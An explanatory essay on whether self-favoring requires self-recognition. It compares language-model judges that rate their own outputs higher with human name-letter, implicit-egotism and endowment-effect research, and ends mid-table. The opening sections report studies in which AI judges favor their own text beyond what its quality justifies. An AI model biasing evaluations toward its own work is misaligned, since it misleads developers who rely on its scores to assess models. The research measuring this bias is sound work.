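# Self-recognition as a precondition for self-favoring in people and language models

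## What it would mean for self-favoring to depend on self-recognition

Self-favoring is the tendency to value something more highly because it is connected to oneself. Psychologists have documented it in people for decades. In the name-letter effect, for example, people choosing the letters they like best tend to favor those in their own names without noticing.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show something similar when developers use them as judges to score or compare text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians, then rank all the answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did, and all eight showed this tendency. Researchers call this self-preference,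 and it counts as bias when the quality of the text does not justify it.

Self-recognition here means telling one's own output, voice, face or possession apart from another's. The claim at issue is that it is a precondition of self-favoring, so that people and models would not favor what is theirs unless they recognized it as their own. The person choosing letters knows their own name but does not notice it in the task. Nobody told the medical judges which answer was theirs, and they may or may not have been able to tell.

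### Three readings of "precondition"

The claim that self-favoring depends on self-recognition may be about a general ability to recognize one's own writing. If so, a judge that cannot tell its own writing from anyone else's should not favor it, and judges that are better at telling the difference should favor their own writing more. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who first tested the idea on language models in detail, framed their hypothesis this way in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) cites earlier findings that some models can identify their own text after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, but that models without post-training cannot.

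A stricter, item-level version of the claim requires the judge to recognize a particular summary or recording as its own and to prefer it for that reason. Suppose a model recognizes its own text in seven of ten cases but favors it in all ten. The three cases where it favors text it didn't recognize count against the item-level claim, but not against the claim about general ability. Panickssery and colleagues say that their control experiments cannot settle the item-level question.

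Self-favoring may instead depend on attribution, meaning that the judge takes the item to be its own, rightly or wrongly, because it worked that out or was told so. With a model, an experimenter can supply the attribution through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) used one line in the system prompt to tell models which model they were, sometimes falsely, and the models' preference for one name over another mostly followed the identity they were given. Saying that a model "believes" such a line is shorthand for how its answers change. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" in a similarly limited sense, without claiming that a model has any notion of itself.

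Attribution doesn't require any ability to recognize text, because a judge that can't pick out its own text can still read a label. So an experiment in which labels change the scores does not show that favoring depends on recognition in either of the other senses.

### Four routes to the same behavior

A judge can end up rating its own item higher in several ways, and only one of them runs through recognition.

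A model may prefer its own answer because that answer really is better, and a strong model that prefers its answers to a weak model's is usually right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates legitimate self-preference, where an independent check agrees that the judge's answer is better, from illegitimate self-preference, where the check favors the rival. Even illegitimate votes may not show self-favoring, because a judge is often unsure about the questions it got wrong, and an unsure judge will sometimes vote for itself by chance. To account for this, the paper uses a control-group baseline, replacing the judge's poor answer with another model's equally poor answer to the same question and subtracting the support that the substitute receives. On one set of open-ended instructions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a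 39.1% chance of winning on average; after the subtraction, 6.8 points remained. Over 37,448 comparisons, about a tenth of the measured bias exceeded the baseline.

Some self-favoring does remain, though. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a reply contains no commas. When a reply failed a criterion, judges could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own.

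A second possibility is that the item is merely familiar. People tend to like what they have encountered before. Researchers usually measure a model's familiarity with a text by its perplexity, which is lower the better the model predicts each word. If the model gives every word a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that most of the judges they tested preferred low-perplexity text, and that this preference was about as strong when neither text was the judge's own. Since a model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, a preference for predictable text would look like a preference for its own.

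Taste in style works much like familiarity. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of judges comparing computer code, Claude chose the documented solution 84% of the time when only one of the two had documentation. Models may also share tastes. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed 21,828 choices that five models had made between human and model descriptions of products, papers and films. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, models were 1.9 percentage points more likely to choose the model description when they had written it themselves, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

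The item may also carry a self-association, a learned link to the self that can act without the person noticing it. Liking one's own initials could work this way. After years of seeing a letter beside their own things, people may find it pleasant without ever thinking "that's mine." This can be hard to distinguish from recognition, which researchers can measure by asking or by watching behavior. If they counted any special treatment of one's own things as recognition, all self-favoring would count as recognition, and the claim that one requires the other could never be shown false. A fair test needs a separate sign of recognition, such as the answer to a direct question.

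Finally, the judge may identify the item as its own and rate it higher for that reason. The hypothesis requires this route.

### Crossing the true source with the stated source

Medical researchers faced a similar problem with drugs, because part of a patient's improvement comes from the chemistry and part from expecting to improve. They addressed it with the balanced placebo design, which *A novel provocation protocol to identify nocebo effects in clinical practice* describes. Some patients get the drug and others get a placebo, and the experimenters tell half of each group that they are getting the drug and the other half that they are getting the placebo. Researchers can then isolate the effect of the chemistry by comparing drug with placebo among patients who all expect a placebo, and the effect of expectation by comparing the two messages among patients who all got the placebo. The drawback,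 as *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* points out, is that the experimenters lie to two of the four groups.

For self-favoring, the two things to cross are actual authorship (who produced the item) and attributed authorship (who the judge thinks produced it). Suppose a judge scores essays out of ten, and only the label matters. The invented scores would look like this:

| | Label reads "yours" | Label reads "someone else's" |
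|---|---|---|
| Judge wrote it | 8 | 6 |
| Someone else wrote it | 8 | 6 |

The label effect is the left column's average minus the right column's, 8 − 6 = 2. The source effect is the top row's average minus the bottom row's, 7 − 7 = 0. If only the true source matters, the numbers turn on their side:

| | Label reads "yours" | Label reads "someone else's" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge wrote it | 8 | 8 |
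| Someone else wrote it | 6 | 6 |

Now the source effect is 2 and the label effect is 0. An experimenter who used only truthful labels would see just the top-left and bottom-right cells, which hold 8 and 6 in both tables, so telling the two situations apart requires false labels. Ansari and colleagues also ran a version with the true authors' names showing, and the judges' lean toward their own answers shrank slightly, by 0.094 positions. That does not quite fit the idea that knowing the author drives the favoring, but without false names the experiment cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the source. A mixed result is also possible. If the top-left cell held 8 and the others held 6, favoring would need both the true tie and the label.

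Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested all four combinations of true source and labeled source. Ten models each picked sets of story ingredients from a shared list, so that prose style could not reveal which model had made a set, and then scored the sets out of seven. Their own sets averaged 4.92 when labeled "your own selection" and 4.50 when credited to another language model. Other models' sets averaged 4.91 and 4.48 under the same two labels. The label therefore moved the scores by about 0.4, and the true source moved them by almost nothing. The small source effect is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers deliberately paired sets that the same judge had scored alike without labels. This pairing isolates the effect of the label, but it also removes most of any source effect in advance.

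A source effect could result from quality, familiarity, self-association, or recognition strong enough to override a false label. Telling these explanations apart requires further controls, such as matching the items for quality and perplexity and asking the judge separately whose work it is looking at.

### How researchers question a model

Most studies of judges use one of two formats. In the pairwise format, the model sees two texts, one its own and one from elsewhere, and picks one. Panickssery and colleagues showed a model two summaries of a news article and asked, in similar wording, either which one it wrote or which one it preferred. In the single-text format, the model sees one summary and either answers yes or no when asked if it wrote the summary, or rates the summary from 1 to 5.

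The researchers usually read more than the bare answer. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one, so an experimenter can look at the probabilities of "1" and "2" at the point where the answer comes. The preference for text 1 is then

score = p("1") / (p("1") + p("2")).

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.20, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. A rating is an average weighted by probability, so 10% on a 3, 60% on a 4 and 30% on a 5 gives 4.2.

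The order in which the two texts appear can seriously distort a model's choice between them. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. In the 27 test runs where Żatuchin could check, order alone decided a median of 40% of the items. The standard remedy is to ask twice, with the positions exchanged, and average the scores. If the model's own text scores 0.75 in first place and 0.45 in second, the average is 0.60, a mild preference. A judge that always picks the first text averages 0.50, the same as a judge with no preference, so a strong position bias can hide a real preference.

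When shown one text at a time and asked whether they wrote it, some models say yes to nearly everything and others say no. GPT-4 rarely said it had written a summary, even when it had. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, correct for this by giving equal weight to the model's own texts and other texts, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, the same as guessing.

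To tell whether a model's preference for its own answers is a bias, researchers need an independent standard. Wataoka and colleagues used human raters. When the humans preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, and when they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The difference, 0.52, is their measure of bias, though it also includes any differences in taste between GPT-4 and people that are unrelated to self-favoring.

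### Why a correlation cannot settle it

If self-favoring depends on self-recognition, judges that are better at recognizing their own text should favor it more. But judges that cannot recognize their own text could produce the same pattern. Suppose a judge answers "which did you write?" by picking the text it prefers. If it prefers its own summary in 70% of pairs, it scores 70% on both recognition and preference. Ten such judges with different percentages would show a perfect correlation between the two scores.

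This is close to what St. Amand and colleagues saw. Models often claimed authorship of the better-looking text, which is called the quality heuristic. They recognized their own work almost perfectly against much weaker models and did worse than chance against stronger ones. In the pairwise format, their answers about authorship and quality were closely correlated. The heuristic is not the full explanation, since most of the models still beat chance against equally strong models. Lehr and colleagues raise a different worry, that a model may regard a certain style as good and write in it, as a person might imitate an admired author. The style would then explain both the recognition and the preference.

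A stronger test is to change how well the judge recognizes its own text, leave the texts alone, and check whether the favoring changes. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. Panickssery and colleagues used it to teach models to pick out their own summaries. Because the texts stay the same, a change in their quality cannot explain a change in the scores. But the training may alter more than recognition. A model that has practiced choosing its own text when asked which one it wrote might also choose it when asked which is better, or might become more sensitive to style. St. Amand and colleagues addressed the concern about style by training models to claim a different model's text as their own, and the favoring shifted toward that text.

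To test whether self-favoring requires self-recognition, an experimenter has to remove recognition, for example by disguising a person's voice or rewording a model's text, and see whether the favoring disappears. If training increased recognition and favoring rose too, that would show only that recognition can increase favoring, since quality, familiarity or self-association might have been enough to produce favoring before the training. Rewording also changes how predictable the text is and sometimes how good it is, so the removal test needs its own controls.

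## Letters of one's own name, and the claim that names steer life choices

Researchers can test whether self-favoring needs recognition by studying something whose connection to the self is so slight that people overlook it, such as the letters of their own names.

The Belgian psychologist Jozef Nuttin had the idea on a highway around 1977, when he noticed that the license plates of some passing cars gave him a pleasant feeling and that these plates contained letters of his own name. Hoorens (2015), in *What’s Really in a Name-Letter Effect?*, recounts that Nuttin waited seven years to publish the data from his first studies because he knew how surprising they would seem.

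### Nuttin's paired lists

People tend to like common letters more than rare ones, and common letters appear in more names, so a simple survey could find that people like the letters in their own names even if names had no effect on their preferences. Nuttin (1985), in *Narcissism beyond Gestalt and awareness*, controlled for this by having two people judge the same letters.

Suppose the two are Irma Maes and Jef Jacobs. The experimenter works backward through Irma's first name and pairs each letter with one that isn't in her name, so A goes with U, M with D, R with T, and I with G. The experimenter does the same with her surname and with both of Jef's names, which adds pairs such as F with H and J with K. Irma and Jef each get the whole list of pairs, with no names shown, and circle the letter they find more attractive in each pair, quickly and without thinking it over.

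If J is just a nicer letter than K, Irma and Jef should both tend to circle it. But if Jef circles J more often than Irma does, and Irma circles R more often than Jef does, the letters' look, sound and frequency in Dutch can't explain the difference, because these are the same for both people.

Nuttin tested this with 38 schoolgirls and then with 98 university students. Both groups chose the letters of their own names more often than their partners chose those same letters. He also varied the task for the students. Some saw three letters at a time, some crossed out the letters they liked least, and some had lists without Q, X, Y and Z, which are rare in Dutch. The preference appeared in every version, and it remained when he left the initials out.

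The paired lists show that the preference exists better than they measure its size. Irma and Jef both have an A, an E and an S, so if Irma likes her own letters, she will also choose some of Jef's, which narrows the measured gap between her preference for her letters and for his. Nuttin kept the overlap small by pairing people whose names had no syllable in common. Loosen, a colleague in Nuttin's department, argued in 1990 that the whole effect was spurious because people had chosen their partners' letters implausibly rarely. Hoorens points out that this argument wrongly assumes Nuttin paired people at random.

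A 1987 follow-up used a simpler task that gives a better idea of the effect's size. Students at 13 European universities, 2,047 in all and working in 12 languages, each marked their six favorite letters. On average, a letter was chosen by 30% of the people who had it in their names and 20% of those who didn't. For initials the figure was 46%. Someone picking six of 26 letters at random would include any given letter 23% of the time. The preference for name letters was not statistically significant in the Hungarian, Portuguese and Italian samples, but later researchers have found it in Cyrillic, Thai and Japanese script. A 2012 meta-analysis that Hoorens cites found no sign that journals had published only positive results.

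Kitayama and Karasawa (1997), in *Implicit Self-Esteem in Japan*, extended the finding to birthdays. Earlier studies had repeatedly failed to find Japanese participants rating themselves highly when asked directly, so the two researchers looked for positive feelings about the self indirectly. Their participants preferred the letters in their own names and the numbers in their own birthdays.

They also introduced a correction that many later studies use. If people without a K in their names rate K 4.0 out of 7 on average, and Karen rates it 5.5, her score for that letter is 5.5 − 4.0 = 1.5. This removes the effect of K's general popularity. Karen might still give every letter high marks, so some researchers also subtract her average rating for the letters that are not in her name.

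### Why people like their own letters

The most obvious rival explanation is repeated exposure. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed that people like nonsense words better the more often they have heard them, which he called the mere exposure effect. Nuttin's design rules out exposure to the language in general, since Irma and Jef read the same Dutch. But it doesn't rule out exposure to one's own name, since Jef, unlike Irma, has written a J at the top of every school exercise.

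Hoorens and Nuttin found in 1993 that people overestimate how often the letters of their names occur in everyday language, as one would expect if those letters seemed especially familiar. Hoorens reports, however, that people who are fond of their names prefer the letters in them more strongly than other people do, yet don't overestimate the letters' frequency any more. If familiarity produced the preference, people with a stronger preference should also have overestimated more. The result was the same whether the researchers asked people how much they liked their names or inferred it from the size of their signatures.

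People also don't seem to favor the letter that stands for their country. Nuttin's Norwegian students were no fonder of N, for Norge, than students elsewhere. Cars in Hungary carried a sticker with an H, but this didn't make Hungarians like the letter more. Seeing a letter often was apparently not enough, even when it stood for something people belonged to. Exposure probably still contributes, but it can't by itself explain why people prefer the letters in their own names.

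Another suggestion is that people prefer the letters they learned to write first, which for many children are the letters of their names. If so, the preference should be strongest in young writers and then fade, but Hoorens and others found that it grows over the primary school years. It also appears in alphabets that people learn later, when they no longer start with their names. Bulgarians and Thais who had learned the Roman alphabet preferred their name letters in it. Poles did not show the preference in Cyrillic, and Hoorens attributes this to their reluctance to learn Russian, which was compulsory at the time.

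The best-supported explanation is spillover. Most people think well of themselves, and the good feeling spreads to their name and then to its letters. This fits the finding that people who like their names like the letters more, and it partly accounts for the Poles, whose distaste for the language may have cancelled the good feeling. It also fits evidence from name changes. People who took a spouse's surname had come to like its initial within two years, and still preferred the initial of their birth name decades into the marriage.

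This account is weakest in its appeal to self-esteem. If the preference comes from a good opinion of oneself, people with a better opinion should show more of it. Many researchers take this for granted and use letter ratings as a measure of self-esteem that people can't easily fake. Yet the average correlation between liking one's initials and scores on the standard self-esteem questionnaire is only 0.12, so each accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in the other. Either the ratings reflect feelings that people don't report on questionnaires, or they reflect little of what psychologists mean by self-esteem. Hoorens avoids the phrase "implicit self-esteem" because it is unclear what the scores measure. The letter can be linked to the self in either case, but how much that link has to do with a person's overall self-regard is much less settled.

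### Quick answers and threats to the self

In 2001, Koole, Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg tested whether the preference for name letters comes from thinking or from a faster process. They asked some participants to follow their gut feelings about the letters and others to think their ratings over and prepare to explain them. The preference was stronger in the first group. In two further experiments, people who liked their name letters more also described themselves more positively, but only if they rated themselves quickly or while another task occupied their attention.

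If people favored a letter because they recognized it as their own, extra time should strengthen the preference, since it gives them more chances to make the connection. Here it weakened the preference. Another reading is that people who stop to think may notice the connection, decide that it's a silly reason to like a letter, and correct for it. Hoorens mentions experiments from as early as 1940 which suggest that people rate things less favorably once they are fully aware that the things are tied to themselves. On either reading, people can favor their own letters without noticing the connection, and on the second, noticing it weakens the preference.

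Some researchers have also tried changing how people feel about themselves just before they choose. Jones, Pelham and colleagues (2002), in *Name Letter Preferences Are Not Merely Mere Exposure*, argued that preferring the letters of one's own name helps people regulate their view of themselves. If so, the preference should change when something threatens that view. *Name letter matching and implicit egotism* describes a test in which students thought about the good or bad qualities of themselves or a friend, then listed things they liked. The researchers counted how often consonants in the names of those things matched consonants in the students' own names. Matches were more common after students had thought about their own bad qualities.

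In another experiment, men wrote about their flaws as a potential dating partner and then looked at a woman's personal ad. Pelham, Carvallo and Jones, in *Implicit Egotism* (2005), report that these men were especially drawn to her when her screen name contained the first letters of their own surname. For example, a man named Eric Pelham would prefer STACEY_PEL to STACEY_SMI. Writing about his faults for ten minutes does not change how often he has seen the letters P, E and L, so exposure does not easily explain why the preference would rise, but an account based on feelings about the self predicts it.

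### From letters to dentists

In *Why Susie sells seashells by the seashore*, Pelham, Mirenberg and Jones (2002) proposed that the same unconscious attraction also affects where people live and what they do for a living. They called this implicit egotism and supported it with ten studies, most of which used public records.

One of the studies used death records of more than 75,000 women named Florence, Georgia, Louise or Virginia. On average, these women lived in the state resembling their name (Florida, Georgia, Louisiana or Virginia) 44% more often than chance would predict. Because this may simply reflect parents in Virginia naming their daughters Virginia, the researchers looked separately at women who had applied for a Social Security card in one state and died in another. The pattern also appeared in this group.

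The best-known example is about dentists. In the 1990 US census, Jerry, Dennis and Walter were the 39th, 40th and 41st most common first names for men. If names had nothing to do with careers, the three should be about equally common among dentists. A national directory listed 482 dentists named Dennis, 257 named Jerry and 270 named Walter. An equal split would give about 336 of each, so there were 43% more Dennises than expected.

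The researchers recognized that people must know when they live in a state that shares their name, so they also used looser matches, in which only the first few letters are the same. A dentist named Dennis, for example, might never connect the two. The researchers later added studies of streets, towns and marriages. By 2005 Pelham and colleagues considered it established "beyond a reasonable doubt" that implicit egotism influences important decisions, and textbooks took up the finding.

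### Counting Dennises among the lawyers

In *Spurious?*, Uri Simonsohn (2011) re-examined the field studies one by one. He reproduced most of the original patterns and found them large and statistically solid, but objected that parents do not choose names at random. A name carries information about when, where and to whom a person was born, and these things also affect careers, homes and marriages.

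With the dentists, the trouble is age. The census counts everyone alive, including people who have retired. Walter is an older name than Dennis, so in 1990 there were about as many Walters as Dennises in the country but fewer of them were still working. That should make Dennises look too common in any profession. Simonsohn checked by counting the same three names in a directory of lawyers:

| | Dennis | Jerry | Walter | Dennis as share of the three |
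|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentists | 482 | 257 | 270 | 48% |
| Lawyers | 2,889 | 1,411 | 2,000 | 46% |

The name Dennis does not resemble the word "lawyer", yet there were 38% more lawyers named Dennis than an equal split would give. If the lawyers show how common Dennis is among working professionals, about 463 of the 1,009 dentists should have been named Dennis. The actual number was 482. That is 146 more than an equal split would give, but only 19 more than the lawyers' share would give, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

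This rules out the 43% surplus. The true surplus could be zero, but with only a thousand dentists, the counts are also compatible with a surplus of about 10%, which would still be much smaller than the original claim.

The researchers had also compared dentists directly with lawyers, using names that begin with Den- and La-. Among women, they found 1,512 lawyers with La- names, where chance predicted about 1,503. Age could explain even that difference of nine. In 1970 the United States had three lawyers for every dentist, and by 2000 it had six. Names in Den- fell steeply after the 1960s, while names in La- held steady. Younger professionals were therefore more likely to be lawyers and less likely to have a Den- name, which would link names to jobs even if people were not drawn to jobs that resemble their names.

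The same problem turned up with Georges and Geoffreys in the geosciences. Since 1950 they had written 24% more geoscience dissertations than men with comparably common names, but they had also written 32% more in all the other sciences combined. The "Geo" in their names therefore doesn't explain why more of them became geoscientists.

Ethnicity matters most for marriages. To test whether people marry others with their own surname unusually often, researchers calculate the rate expected by chance, multiplying the share of grooms who have each name by the share of brides who have it. If 1% of grooms and 1% of brides are Smiths, chance predicts that one marriage in 10,000 will join two Smiths. This assumes that everyone chooses from the same pool of possible spouses. But in Texas in 2001, 63% of grooms named Patel married a bride named Patel, because people of Indian descent often marry each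 other and Patel is a common Indian surname. Chance predicted 251 same-name marriages statewide that year, and four surnames, Patel, Nguyen, Kim and Tran, accounted for 217. Even if all other surnames had matched only as often as chance predicts, the total would have been 86% higher than predicted.

Simonsohn therefore looked only at people with common Hispanic surnames. Grooms named Gonzalez still married a bride named Gonzalez more often than other grooms did (32.1% against 19.3%), but they were no more likely than others to marry a Gonzales (10.6% against 10.8%). If people were attracted to the letters of their own name, changing the final letter should not eliminate the effect, particularly since the men reading personal ads had responded to just three shared letters. Pelham suggested in an interview that people might be repelled by names that are almost the same as their own. That might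 explain the result for Gonzalez and Gonzales, but Simonsohn also found no effect for less similar pairs such as Mora and Morales.

His own explanation is that some brides had already taken the groom's surname before the wedding, so the relationship led to the shared name rather than the reverse. Of the 1,484 same-name marriages in Texas in 2001, at least 68 were between people who had divorced each other and were remarrying. The true number must be higher, since only some states' records were searchable and couples can come to share a name in other ways, such as through an earlier religious wedding.

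The researchers had also found that people named Williams were unusually common in places such as Williamsburg. Simonsohn had an assistant look up the founders of towns where the matching surname was most concentrated. Of the 95 towns whose founders the assistant could identify, 72% were founded by someone with that surname. The founders' descendants would share the town's name without having moved there because of its letters.

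The women who had moved to Virginia are harder to explain away, since the original study had tried to exclude people born there. But people then often got their social security cards years after birth, so a girl who was born in Virginia, moved away, got her card in Ohio and later returned would be counted as a newcomer. Names popular in one state are also popular in its neighbors, where many newcomers come from. Simonsohn instead tested whether people stay longer in a state whose name resembles their own. The eight first names in the original studies were 27% more common than expected among people who had got their cards in the matching state, but people with those names were no more likely than anyone else to stay there.

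One result avoided these problems, but Simonsohn could not reproduce it in larger samples. People seemed disproportionately likely to end up in towns that matched their birthdays, such as Two Harbors for those born on February 2, which is hard to explain otherwise because parents cannot choose a birthday to suit a town. In the original sample of 485 people, 94 had died in a town whose name contained their birthday number, when chance predicted 70. Simonsohn repeated the analysis using only the day of the month, which gave him a much larger sample, and found 967 matches where chance predicted 954.5. He also found no effect when he searched the addresses of 12.8 million New York voters for matching street, house and apartment numbers. The laboratory effect was already a weak basis for the claim, because Kitayama and Karasawa had found no significant preference for birthday numbers below 12,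 and the numbers in the town names only ran from two to eight.

### The replies

Pelham replied almost at once, in a comment that Gelman (2011) posted on his statistics blog. Pelham praised Simonsohn for raising the standard of proof but argued that several of Simonsohn's tests were biased against the hypothesis and had less power to detect it than they seemed to. He wrote that people in the Texas marriage data did marry their near-namesakes more often than expected, even by Simonsohn's strict method, when the results were averaged over the pairs of first names that most resemble each other, such as Eric and Erica or Carl and Carla. He also asked why an effect that Simonsohn accepts in the laboratory should vanish outside it.

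Simonsohn called these arguments "half-baked." In his own analysis of twelve pairs of names, he had compared each name with others whose bearers choose similar spouses. For Andrew, he used men's names whose bearers married Katys and Michelles at the same rate as Andrews did, rather than any common male name. None of the twelve pairs then showed a significant surplus, and the overall ratio was between 1.00 and 1.01. Picking out the most similar pairs afterward is a reasonable way to look for a small effect, but it also makes a chance finding more likely, so the result would need to be confirmed in a fresh set of records to be convincing.

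Pelham's reply rests on a more general argument about moderators, the conditions that make an effect stronger or weaker. Pelham and colleagues had reported in 2005 that implicit egotism is stronger for women's first names than for men's, which matches laboratory findings, and stronger for rare names, which identify a person more precisely. A confound would have to produce this whole pattern. Pelham and Mauricio Carvallo pursued the idea in their 2015 paper on moderators, *When Tex and Tess Carpenter Build Houses in Texas*.

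The argument is good in principle but hard to apply to rare names, which tend to cluster in a particular generation or ethnic group, so the confounds grow along with the effect. The clearest example is again Texas, where Patels and Kims made up a few hundredths of a percent of the marriages and married their namesakes thousands of times more often than chance would predict. Occupational surnames pose a separate problem, because families can pass down both the name and the trade.

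The evidence on employers has much the same problem as the evidence on towns. In 2008 two Belgian researchers found, in records of about half a million employees, that people were 13% more likely than expected to work for a company that shared their initial. Simonsohn objected that family firms often carry the family's name and employ its members. Language could also produce the match, because people and companies tend to have Flemish names in the north of Belgium and French names in the south, and the two sets of names differ in their initials. He suggested repeating the analysis without people who shared all three recorded letters with their company, but as far as he knew in 2011, the researchers had not done so.

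In a study published in 2023, Promothesh Chatterjee, Himanshu Mishra and Arul Mishra at the University of Utah tested whether someone named Dennis is more likely to be a dentist than a lawyer, and to live in Denver than in Cleveland. IFLScience reports that they used language models trained on web pages, tweets, news and books to measure how closely first names were associated with professions and cities across millions of mentions. They found links between the first letter of a name and the choice of both profession and city. According to PsyPost, the link with professions strengthened for women over the decades, which the researchers attribute to women's growing freedom to choose a career. The link was weaker where more people had a higher education.

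The Utah results are evidence that names and professions sharing a first letter appear together in text more often than one would expect, but they are weaker evidence about why. Women's names and women's jobs both changed greatly over the twentieth century, so a link that strengthens over time might reflect women's greater freedom to choose jobs, or it might reflect two trends that happened to coincide, as with the lawyers and the Den- names. The data also don't follow individual people over time, so they can't show anyone choosing a job.

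The strongest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from donations after hurricanes. In a 2008 study, Chandler, Griffin and Sorensen compared Red Cross donors just before and just after each storm. The share of donors who had the same initial as the hurricane rose after every storm, and overall there were 24% more such donors than expected. Meteorologists don't choose a storm's name with the donors in mind, so age, ethnicity and family history can't account for the rise. Simonsohn accepts this result and suggests that a slight preference can tip a decision when people are nearly indifferent, as they may be between disaster appeals. This is less likely to apply to marriage, because few people are nearly indifferent about whom they marry.

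The preference for one's own letters is well established, and it probably sways some small choices between options that are about equally good. Most of the evidence that it steers people toward a state, a profession or a spouse has not held up, although an effect too small to detect in these records remains possible.

### Liking a letter without noticing why

The implications of the letter preference for recognition depend on how much people notice while choosing. Nuttin and later researchers thought people noticed very little. Pelham writes that almost none of the participants in his laboratory studies could give the true reason for their preferences.

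The usual task has changed since 1985. Instead of circling letters in a disguised list, people now rate the whole alphabet one letter at a time, and it's hard to rate one's own initials without thinking of one's name. *More Complex than Previously Thought* cites a 2008 finding that up to 85% of people can become aware that the task has to do with themselves, which makes it hard to treat every letter rating as unconscious. Hoorens points out, however, that people may think of their name when they see an initial and still not realize that this is affecting their rating.

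Better evidence comes from experiments in which people had no chance to notice their initials. *Masked affective priming by name letters* (2005) tested 60 participants by flashing initials, hiding the letters behind a mask, and then showing a positive or negative word. Before words about how someone treats others, such as "honest" or "cruel," people's own initials acted as something pleasant, compared with another participant's initials. The result is only partial, because there was no overall effect before words about a person's own state, such as "healthy" or "lonely."

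The most direct test used numbers that initially had no connection to anyone. As Pelham and colleagues describe it, participants did 30 rounds of a simple task with strings of letters. At the start of each round, the screen showed either 16 or 24 for 14 milliseconds, then a name for the same length of time. One number always came before the participant's own full name, and the other before somebody else's. Participants then saw a photograph of a woman in a jersey with 16 or 24 on it. They liked her more when she wore the number that had come before their own name.

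Something in the participants evidently responded to their names, because the two numbers had different effects. But 16 was not their number, and they had no reason to think it was; they had only learned to associate it with themselves.

The letter preference seems to work in the same way, with years of signatures and name tags in place of 30 flashes on a screen. It depends on the self, because a stranger who judges the same letters does not share the preference. The person must also have been able to recognize their own name at some point, or the link could hardly have formed. But they don't have to identify the letter as their own when choosing it, or believe it is theirs in any sense. Jef can circle the J without knowing of any reason except that he likes how it looks.

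## Objects people have been given

People can like a letter without noticing that it comes from their own name, but they usually know which objects belong to them. If an experimenter hands a student a mug and says it's theirs to keep, the student doesn't need to recognize it by its appearance. If the mug is identical to every other mug in the box and the student values it more, the reason must be their relation to it.

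Using identical objects avoids a problem with comparing pieces of writing, which differ in quality and style as well as in who wrote them. If the experimenter also decides at random who gets a mug, owners and non-owners should on average have the same taste in mugs. Researchers do something similar with models when they put different authorship labels on identical items. However, the owners in the mug experiments knew what they owned, so we can't tell directly from the results what would happen if they didn't.

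### Liking a thing for being one's own

In 1992 the psychologist James Beggan asked people to rate several objects in what they thought was a study of consumer preferences. People who owned one of the objects, an insulator for cold drinks, rated it more favorably than people who didn't, as Shu describes in *Is the Endowment Effect Due to Loss Aversion or Mere Ownership?* Beggan called this the mere ownership effect. Nobody had to sell the insulator or give it up, so fear of losing it doesn't easily explain the higher ratings.

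In a second experiment, Beggan found that the owners' greater exposure to the object didn't explain the effect either. In a third, people who had just failed at a task favored their own object more strongly. Threats to people's self-image similarly strengthened their preference for the letters in their own names.

Later results are mixed. Ziano, Yao and colleagues (2020) report in *Impact of ownership on liking and value* that in 1997 Barone, Shimp and Sprott tried to repeat and extend Beggan's work and found little support for it. One of their studies, with 149 people, found almost no difference between owners and non-owners. They suspected that the experimenters might have influenced the original ratings.

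Ziano and colleagues repeated two experiments in which people only imagined owning something. In the first, people imagined selling or buying a camera. The original sellers had set prices about one standard deviation higher than the buyers, but in the new samples the difference was a tenth of a standard deviation or less. In the second, people who imagined owning a bottle of wine asked for a price that was higher by half a standard deviation or slightly more, which matches the original result. The effect therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers set up the situation.

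### What people ask for a mug

Economists study a related finding, the endowment effect, in which people ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. The best-known demonstration is in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990). The experimenters first had 44 Cornell students trade tokens they would redeem for cash. The redemption value differed from student to student, so a student whose token was worth $4.25 had a reason to sell it for more.

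The researchers then gave the students in every other seat a Cornell coffee mug, which cost $6 at the campus bookstore. Everyone examined a mug, either their own or a neighbor's. For each price on a list, the owners marked whether they would sell, and the others marked whether they would buy.

If owning a mug doesn't change how much a student values it, the 22 students who like the mug most should end up with the 22 mugs. About half of those students will already have one by chance, so about 11 mugs should change hands. In the three token markets, where the same reasoning applies, the students made 12, 11 and 10 trades. In four rounds with the mugs, they made 4, 1, 2 and 2. The median owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, while the median non-owner offered $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 after that.

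The tokens traded under the same rules as the mugs, so if the students had misunderstood the forms, or had asked for too much out of a habit of haggling, the token markets should have been distorted too. Some early readers still suspected that students were trying to influence the market price, so the researchers ran a version with a randomly drawn price, where nobody could gain by misstating what the mug was worth to them. In that version, the median seller wanted $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25.

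Two further experiments added a group of choosers, who did not own a mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the cash. The median values were:

| | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
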